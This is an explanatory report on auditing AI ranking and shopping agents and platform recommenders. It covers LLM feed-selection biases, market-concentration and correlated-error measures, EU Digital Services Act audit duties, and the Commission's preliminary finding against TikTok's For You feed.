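An agent that selects posts allocates attention instead of money. Pagan, Barrie and colleagues (2026) note in *Polarization by Default* that X was using the language model Grok to rank its feeds by November 2025, and that Bluesky has launched Attie, an app that uses Claude to build feeds from users' descriptions.

The researchers tested GPT-4o Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash on real posts from Twitter, Bluesky and Reddit. In each trial, a model read 100 randomly drawn posts and picked ten. It saw only the text, without names or like counts. The six instructions ranged from "Rank these posts" to requests for popular, engaging, informative or controversial posts. The researchers ran each of the 54 combinations of model, site and instruction 100 times.

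To measure bias, the researchers subtracted the average for all 100 posts from the average for the chosen ten.

| Feature of the posts | Across the three models | Effect of the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Polarising | All favoured it, by about 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1 | Changed the size, but rarely the direction |
| Toxic | Little overall bias | Favoured under "engaging", avoided under "informative" |
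| Negative in tone | All slightly favoured it | Strongest under "engaging", slightly reversed under "informative" |
| Left-leaning author (Twitter only) | All favoured it | Almost disappeared under "popular" |
| Author's gender (Twitter only) | Directions differed | Small effects throughout |

The plain instruction to rank the posts produced one of the strongest preferences for polarising posts (0.21). Pagan and colleagues conclude that an instruction without a stated aim, like a chronological feed, isn't a neutral baseline.

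The polarisation score may partly measure whether a post is about public affairs. The average score was 0.45 on Twitter, 0.80 on Bluesky and 0.82 on Reddit, which is close to the share of posts about news and social issues on each site (45, 78 and 82 percent). If it does, a preference for news over diary entries would look like a preference for polarisation. An auditor could separate the two by comparing posts on the same topic.

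Left-leaning authors wrote 17.9 percent of the Twitter posts and right-leaning authors wrote 43.4 percent. The models raised the left-leaning share by about 9 points, to about 27 percent, and lowered the right-leaning share by about 4 points, to about 39 percent. On these averages, right-leaning authors still got more places, although Pagan and colleagues say the models inverted the political balance of the pool. The researchers had to infer authors' politics and could not do so for more than a third of them.

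The models' input did not include who wrote each post, so this bias must come from the text. A perturbation test that swapped the authors' names would not detect it, and hiding the names would not remove it.

### Measuring an agent's effect on a market

The auditor first measures each seller's market share by giving the agent the same options many times, in a new random order each time, and counting its choices. Suppose four equally good sellers get these shares, in percent.

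| Seller | Agent 1, old version | Agent 1, new version | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 20 | 60 |
| B | 20 | 70 | 30 |
| C | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Economists often measure concentration by adding the squares of the sellers' shares. For both versions of agent 1, the sum is 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54. It would be 0.25 if all four sellers had equal shares and 1 if one seller had everything.

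Concentration doesn't show whether the same sellers stay on top, so the auditor also needs a measure of stability:

purchases that move = ½ × Σ |new share − old share|

Here that is ½ × (50 + 50 + 0 + 0), or 50 percent. Half of all purchases went to a different seller after the update, although concentration stayed the same. Some purchases shift between runs by chance, so the auditor should run the old version twice and compare the 50 percent with the difference between those two runs.

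To estimate the whole market, the auditor weights each agent by the number of purchases it makes. If the new version of agent 1 makes 60 percent of purchases and agent 2 makes the rest, A gets 36 percent of sales and B gets 54 percent. The agents' different favourites partly balance each other. D still gets nothing, because both agents exclude it.

### When different models make the same mistakes

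No audit of a single agent can detect Seller D's problem. Suppose three agents each wrongly exclude 10 percent of good sellers. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three exclude the same good seller is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. If a shared flaw makes them all exclude the same sellers, the chance is 1 in 10. Among 10,000 good sellers, about 10 can't reach any customer through an agent in the first case, and 1,000 can't in the second.

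Each agent's error rate is the same whether the three agents wrongly exclude different sellers or the same ones, and so is the average seller's loss. But a seller excluded by one agent can stay in business on orders from the other two, while a seller excluded by all three may have to close, and its customers can't get around the exclusion by switching agents.

An auditor can compare two agents with the ratio

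P(both exclude a good seller) / (P(agent 1 does) × P(agent 2 does))

A ratio of 1 means the mistakes are independent. If each agent errs 10 percent of the time, the highest possible ratio is 10. The calculation should include only good sellers, because agents should all reject bad ones. The calculation also requires cases with a known right answer, such as identical products at different prices.

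There is little evidence on how far the agents' mistakes overlap. *A Cue's Hidden Price* reports that models share some responses to marketing cues. In the mock shop, all three agents penalised the Sponsored tag and rewarded the Overall Pick badge, but they favoured different columns. A seller in a bad column for one agent could therefore do well with another, while a seller without the badge was at a disadvantage with all three.

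Pagan and colleagues attribute the biases shared by their three models to similar training data. That is plausible, but models with the same biases can still pick different posts. An auditor could count the posts that two models both pick and compare that count with the number expected by chance, which is one on average if each model picks ten of 100 posts at random. The study's design allows this comparison because the random draw of posts for each trial didn't depend on the model.

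In a small test by Li, Gemini 3.6 Flash made the same purchase as GPT-6 Sol in all 120 cases when it received the same questions and answers. But each case had only two products, and a simple formula responded to the steering questions in much the same way, so the agreement may reflect how little information the models had.

Some agents with different names run on the same model, so they will share mistakes. An auditor should ask which model each agent uses before counting them as separate choices for customers.

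### What a mock-up leaves out

In a mock shop the auditor controls the page, but in a real shop the platform decides which products appear and where. Shares measured under random order therefore reflect the agent's choices, not the shares sellers would get in the real shop. To estimate those, an auditor could combine the fitted position effects with a record of where each seller's products usually appear. A company's shopping assistant may also have instructions, search tools and commercial partnerships that the bare model in a test lacks.

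The customers in these tests are either unusually vague or invented. Real customers have past orders and favourite brands, which could spread purchases over more sellers. In Li's experiment and the simulated restaurant market, the researchers made up the value of each purchase, so a loss of benefit isn't a measured loss to anyone.

A mock shop also resets after every purchase, so a product's early sales can't increase its later ones. Suppose GPT-4.1 chooses between two products that are equally well placed and identical except that one has 400 reviews and the other 100. According to the fitted values, the first gets 74 percent of sales. That is less than its 80 percent share of the reviews, so if reviews follow sales, the gap between the two products' shares will slowly close. But if the shop gives the Overall Pick tag to whichever product sells more, the leader gets 86 percent of sales and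 the gap widens. The 500 random pages provide the data for both calculations, but they can't show how the shop awards the tag.

Platforms and sellers will also adapt to agents. Affonso simulated this with six sellers, a platform and an agent whose biases follow a formula based on earlier measurements, including those from the mock shop. When only the sellers learned to exploit the agent, consumers did 10 percent better than in a fair market, because the better sellers could afford more persuasive listings. Consumers did 27 percent worse when only the platform learned, and 37 percent worse when both did, although the platform and sellers never communicated. The sizes of these effects depend on the formula, and an agent that improved with each update might be harder to exploit. Still, the simulation gives a reason to test a platform's ranking and its sellers' listings together.

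An auditor could get closer to real conditions by asking volunteers to let their own agents shop in real stores and stop before paying. The carts would show what the agents choose for people with real histories, on pages the platform arranged. To measure actual market shares, the auditor would need purchase records from the companies that run the agents or the shops.

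## What do legally required audits check?

Most auditors have to ask a company for its purchase records or viewing logs, and the company can refuse. The largest platforms in the European Union have less freedom to do so. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), they must assess the risks their services create, pay for an independent audit every year and give researchers access to data. (The Digital Markets Act is a separate law, about how they treat competing businesses.)

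### Four duties for the largest platforms

These duties apply to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Facebook, TikTok and Amazon are among them. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). It classed ChatGPT as a search engine, and its search function has 159.1 million users, according to *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026). The three services had until the end of November to comply (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*), so their first audits are still to come.

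| Article | Who acts | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 34 | The platform | Assess "systemic risks" every year, including those its recommender system creates or worsens |
| 35 | The platform | Take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks |
| 37 | An independent auditor | Check every year whether the platform has met its obligations, and report the result |
| 40 | The platform | Give regulators and approved researchers access to data |

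*Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) names KPMG, EY and Deloitte among the auditing firms. A platform that gets a negative result must correct the problem and document how. The Commission receives the audit reports, can open its own investigation, and can fine a platform up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover.

A further EU regulation sets rules for how auditors work. It defines a test as a measurement, experiment or other check of compliance, which can include checks of algorithmic systems. If auditors rely on a sample, they must choose its size and method without interference from the platform, and keep the risk of missing a breach low. They also need a materiality threshold, the point beyond which a platform's errors would reasonably affect the audit's conclusions. But Sekwenz, Winkler and colleagues (2026) find in *Click, Branch, Audit* that the law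 doesn't specify how to assess many of the risks or which indicators to use.

### Systemic risks and selection rates

Article 34 lists four kinds of systemic risk: the spread of illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to elections, public debate and public security; and harm involving gender-based violence, public health or people's well-being. All four concern how a whole service affects many people. For example, if one in 1,000 of TikTok's 169 million monthly users in the EU got stuck in a stream of dieting videos, that would be 169,000 people. An auditor who looked at one randomly chosen user's feed would miss the problem 999 times out of 1,000.

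New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, is much more specific. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates needs a bias audit from the past year and has to publish a summary of it. The auditor compares groups by sex and by race or ethnicity:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose 50 men and 50 women apply, and the tool shortlists 20 men and 10 women. The selection rates are 40 and 20 percent, so the women's impact ratio is 0.5. The law makes the employer publish this figure but doesn't set a minimum.

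If the tool gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median instead of the selection rate. This can be very misleading for a ranking. The two men and two women in the earlier exposure example had scores of 0.82, 0.81, 0.80 and 0.79, with a median of 0.805. Both men are above the median and both women below, so the women's impact ratio is zero, although their scores are only 2.5 percent lower on average. The ratio can also miss a large disparity. If 25 of 50 men and 25 of 50 women score above the median, the ratio is 1, even if the ten highest scores all belong to men and the employer reads only ten applications.

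The New York formula is at least easy to calculate, and its results are easy to compare between employers. The DSA covers far more kinds of harm, but a platform and its auditor first have to decide what to measure.

### TikTok and harm through repetition

On November 6, 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's For You feed breaches the DSA. The more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends, according to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*. The Commission says endless repetition of content about sadness, isolation or body image can damage mental health, especially that of minors and vulnerable adults.

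The investigators deliberately studied videos that were legal and allowed by TikTok's own rules, as Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*. Officials gave the examples of "what I eat in a day" videos and the "SkinnyTok" trend. This choice strengthens the case against the recommender. Because TikTok allows these videos, the alleged harm has to come from how many of them one person sees, and the company cannot answer by removing videos that break its rules.

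The Commission alleges that TikTok failed to adequately assess how its algorithm leads people into rabbit holes or to take effective measures against them. Martin reports that TikTok's own risk assessments had identified some of the issues, but that investigators found its analysis and safeguards inadequate. Officials said that TikTok's method of diversifying the feed doesn't work, that refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and that the "not interested" button stops working after a while.

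Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) quotes the Commission as saying that the button is weak because the algorithm gives viewing time priority over a user's request to see less of something. This could explain why the button reduced unwanted videos in Kaplan and colleagues' tests with fake accounts, yet real people still find it disappointing. They may keep watching videos they have asked not to see. The Commission wants TikTok to stop using viewing time as a signal, rely more on users' stated preferences, make the controls easier to find and test the algorithm regularly.

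The loop might not end if TikTok stopped using viewing time to recommend videos, because it also uses likes. Someone who likes every dieting video could still get more of them, so the regular tests are an important part of the proposed remedy if they measure repetition.

If the Commission confirms the breach, it could fine TikTok up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. TikTok doesn't publish its revenue, but *The DSA's Blind Spot* (Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues, 2026) puts it at about €21 billion in 2024, which would make the maximum fine roughly €1.3 billion. TikTok called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gives users "direct and intuitive control", according to *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects* (2026). The company can now examine the evidence and reply in writing. The European Commission (2026) still described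 the finding as preliminary in a news round-up on November 30.

Outsiders can't yet judge how strong the evidence is. Officials said that mental health specialists and system designers had helped them study some 20,000 videos, and that they had obtained TikTok's internal documents and data. They keep their testing methods secret to stop platforms from gaming them, so nobody else can repeat the tests. As with fake accounts, the number of feeds matters more than the number of videos. However, the duties in Articles 34 and 35 concern risks, so the Commission doesn't have to prove that the feed made a particular person ill.

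### What the risk assessments and audits measure

TikTok's 2025 risk assessment discusses the same problem under the name "Concentrated Content". Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, compares what that assessment promises with the evidence it provides. TikTok accepts that repeated viewing may harm people even when each video follows the rules. It groups this risk with others, including extended use and dangerous challenges, and rates the whole category as medium-high risk before its safeguards and medium after them.

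TikTok's main safeguard is a set of "dispersion" models, meant to avoid showing several similar videos on sensitive themes in a row. The report doesn't specify how much repetition TikTok tolerates. The evidence for the lower rating includes the number of videos that TikTok removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But dispersion applies to videos that TikTok doesn't remove, so a count of removals can't show whether users still get several videos on the same theme in a row. Isola also objects that TikTok measures its user controls by how many people adopt them, which doesn't show whether the controls change the feed.

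*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examined the first DSA audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, from late 2024. It focused on the rules for explaining recommendations, offering users a choice of recommender, protecting minors and targeting advertisements. It found that different auditors approached the same rule in very different ways, and that their technical checks of AI systems lacked depth.

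The auditors followed ISAE 3000, an international standard that developed from financial auditing. It allows them to inspect records and code, watch staff carry out a procedure, interview managers, get confirmation from third parties and repeat a procedure themselves. These methods work well for an approval process that stays the same until somebody changes it. But a feed changes with each user's behaviour, so an auditor can confirm that a safeguard exists and was running on a given day without learning what a 15-year-old sees after watching dieting videos for a month.

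Sekwenz and colleagues argue that audits should rest on samples of content. For a ranking system, the auditor also has to choose the right unit to sample. Suppose 10,000 users each see 200 videos a day. In one version of the feed, every user sees two videos about weight loss. In another, 100 users each see 100 of them and the other 9,900 users each see one. Weight-loss videos make up about 1 percent of all views in both cases, so a random sample of views can't distinguish a harmless feed from one in which they make up half of what 100 people see.

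The auditor needs a random sample of users and each user's complete feed of videos, in order. If 1 percent of users are in a rabbit hole, a sample of 100 users has a 63 percent chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance.

The newest reports don't close this gap. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, point out that the reports don't address whether companies are keeping users safe. They found four common topics in the 2026 filings of 12 services: the EU's guidelines on protecting minors, checks on users' ages, generative AI and scams. How the services rank content isn't one of the four. TikTok, for example, reports that it labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, about 70 percent of them automatically. It isn't clear what share of the AI-generated videos on TikTok that is,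 and the figure doesn't show how often the feed recommended the labelled videos.

### The case for the auditors

To meet some of these criticisms, auditors would have to go beyond what the law requires. The DSA doesn't limit how many similar videos a platform can show in a row, so an auditor who failed TikTok for showing 30 would have to invent a limit. Some of the law's requirements also have no agreed benchmark, such as the rule that platforms explain their recommenders in "plain and intelligible language". Solarova and colleagues accept that very detailed standards could be too rigid for such different platforms. They also recommend a kind of test with fake accounts that they run themselves, so they aren't neutral about which method is best.

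Checking documents and procedures is useful too. Records can show whether engineers tested a safeguard before launch and whether anyone at the company read the results, which an auditor can't learn from a fake account. An annual audit also covers dozens of obligations, most of them unrelated to ranking. To check that a company publishes a contact address or explains why it removed a post, an auditor may only need to inspect records and repeat the procedure.

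A more serious worry is that auditors depend on the platforms that pay them, and the record on this is mixed. According to Scott and Jahangir, FTI Consulting rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors in 2026, for the second year in a row. FTI rejected Pornhub's argument that site-wide age checks would push people towards less safe sites and create privacy risks for adults. So a paid auditor can fail its client, but anyone can see whether a site checks ages. Failing a recommender is harder because the auditor has to produce the evidence first.

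### What inside access adds

With impression logs, an auditor could measure repetition directly. They could count how many users received more than a chosen number of videos on a sensitive theme in a week, see how long runs of such videos lasted, and check what happened after someone pressed "not interested". Unlike fake accounts, the logs cover people of all ages, including those who have used the platform for years.

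Companies also hold the results of past experiments. Martin describes an internal TikTok review, reported by Bloomberg, which showed that the company had denied a control group of about 10 percent of its users design changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The group included a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after viewing a stream of content about sadness and suicide.

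Comparing the groups could show whether the changes reduced repetition, though one death can't show whether they would have protected him. Suppose 3 percent of the control group and 2 percent of other users saw long runs of such videos. If TikTok had chosen the control group at random, this would mean the changes cut the share of affected users by about a third. An auditor with this result wouldn't need to infer the safeguard's effect from the number of videos removed. The case also shows why an auditor should ask how long a company withheld a protection from its control group after it had evidence that the protection worked.

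### Tracing a result to its cause

Logs show what a system recommended but not which part of the system was responsible. *FunnelAudit*, from September 2026, describes a way to identify the responsible part in recommenders that collect candidates through several retrieval routes. For each disputed result, the auditor specifies which routes may be switched off and reruns all the later stages for every combination. With nine such routes, there are 2⁹ = 512 combinations. A route counts as responsible if switching it off changes the result, either on its own or after other routes have been switched off without changing the result. The fewer other routes that must be switched off first, the greater the route's responsibility.

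In the earlier *Mary Poppins* example, seven of the nine routes found the film, but the final ranker ranked it 15th. The route being examined never found the film, but it helped competing films reach the final stage. Switching that route off raised the film to sixth place only when three other routes were already off. An auditor who looked only at the routes that found the film would have missed this one.

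*FunnelAudit* applied the method to 258,809 cases from records of film ratings, beauty products and online retail. At least one of the examined parts was responsible for the result in 4 to 16 percent of cases, depending on the data and on how the system combined its routes. In the remaining cases, no permitted combination of changes altered the result, so the cause lay elsewhere, such as in the final ranker or the user's history. Switching off one part at a time found only 0.36 to 7.45 percent of the pairs of a result and a part responsible for it. A test that changes one thing at a time can therefore fail inside a recommender for much the same reason as it fails on a list.

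Which routes are found responsible for a missing item also depends on details that hardly affect users. Different ways of combining the routes gave different results in at most 2.39 percent of cases, but for the same missing items, the sets of responsible routes differed by 21 to 54 percent on a standard measure of overlap. An auditor therefore needs the exact version of the system that produced the disputed result, and the platform must have kept it.

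The researchers built their own recommender from public data and don't claim that trying every combination would be practical at the scale of a real platform. They tested only the routes and the rule that divides places among them. In the TikTok case, an auditor would want to know whether repetition comes from routes that fetch more of what a user has watched, or from a ranker that gives too much weight to viewing time. The method as tested could address only the first possibility.

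### What outside testing adds

An auditor with inside access still depends on what the platform records and how it labels those records. Solarova and colleagues cite research in which TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34 percent of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything. An auditor who checked only whether each recommendation came with an explanation would have passed these. Showing that the explanations were false required accounts with a known history.

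Outside testers can also check content that the law's or the platform's categories leave out. The DSA bans advertisements based on profiling when a platform knows with reasonable certainty that the user is a minor, but it counts only content that the platform is paid to promote as advertising. In *The DSA's Blind Spot*, Solarova and colleagues ran three pairs of fake TikTok accounts for ten days. Each pair simulated a minor and an adult with the same interests, gender and location. AI models classified 1,346 of the 7,095 recommended videos as commercial in some way.

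The accounts posing as minors got few formal advertisements, and these showed no sign of profiling, so TikTok appeared to comply with the ban. But the accounts also received videos in which influencers or brands promoted products without paying TikTok. These videos closely matched the accounts' interests, with profiling five to eight times as strong as in adults' formal advertisements. The match was closest for videos that didn't disclose their commercial purpose. Three pairs are too few for a precise estimate, and a feed that follows a teenager's interest in make-up will naturally include people selling it. Still, an auditor who stayed within the legal definition of advertising wouldn't have examined most of the commercial videos these accounts received.

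The Commission's investigators used both kinds of evidence against TikTok. One official told reporters that the testing "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". That is plausible for showing that the feed repeats itself, since outsiders can observe repetition. They would find it harder to show how many people are affected, or which part of the system TikTok should change.

Article 40 could combine the strengths of both approaches, because it gives data to researchers whom the platform doesn't pay. Platforms have been slow to cooperate. By October 2025, the Commission had sent four platforms preliminary findings about researchers' access to data, according to EU Reporter (2025). It has since fined X €120 million, partly for shortcomings in that access. Public posts don't show who saw them, so researchers who study rabbit holes also need to request users' viewing histories, with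 safeguards for privacy.
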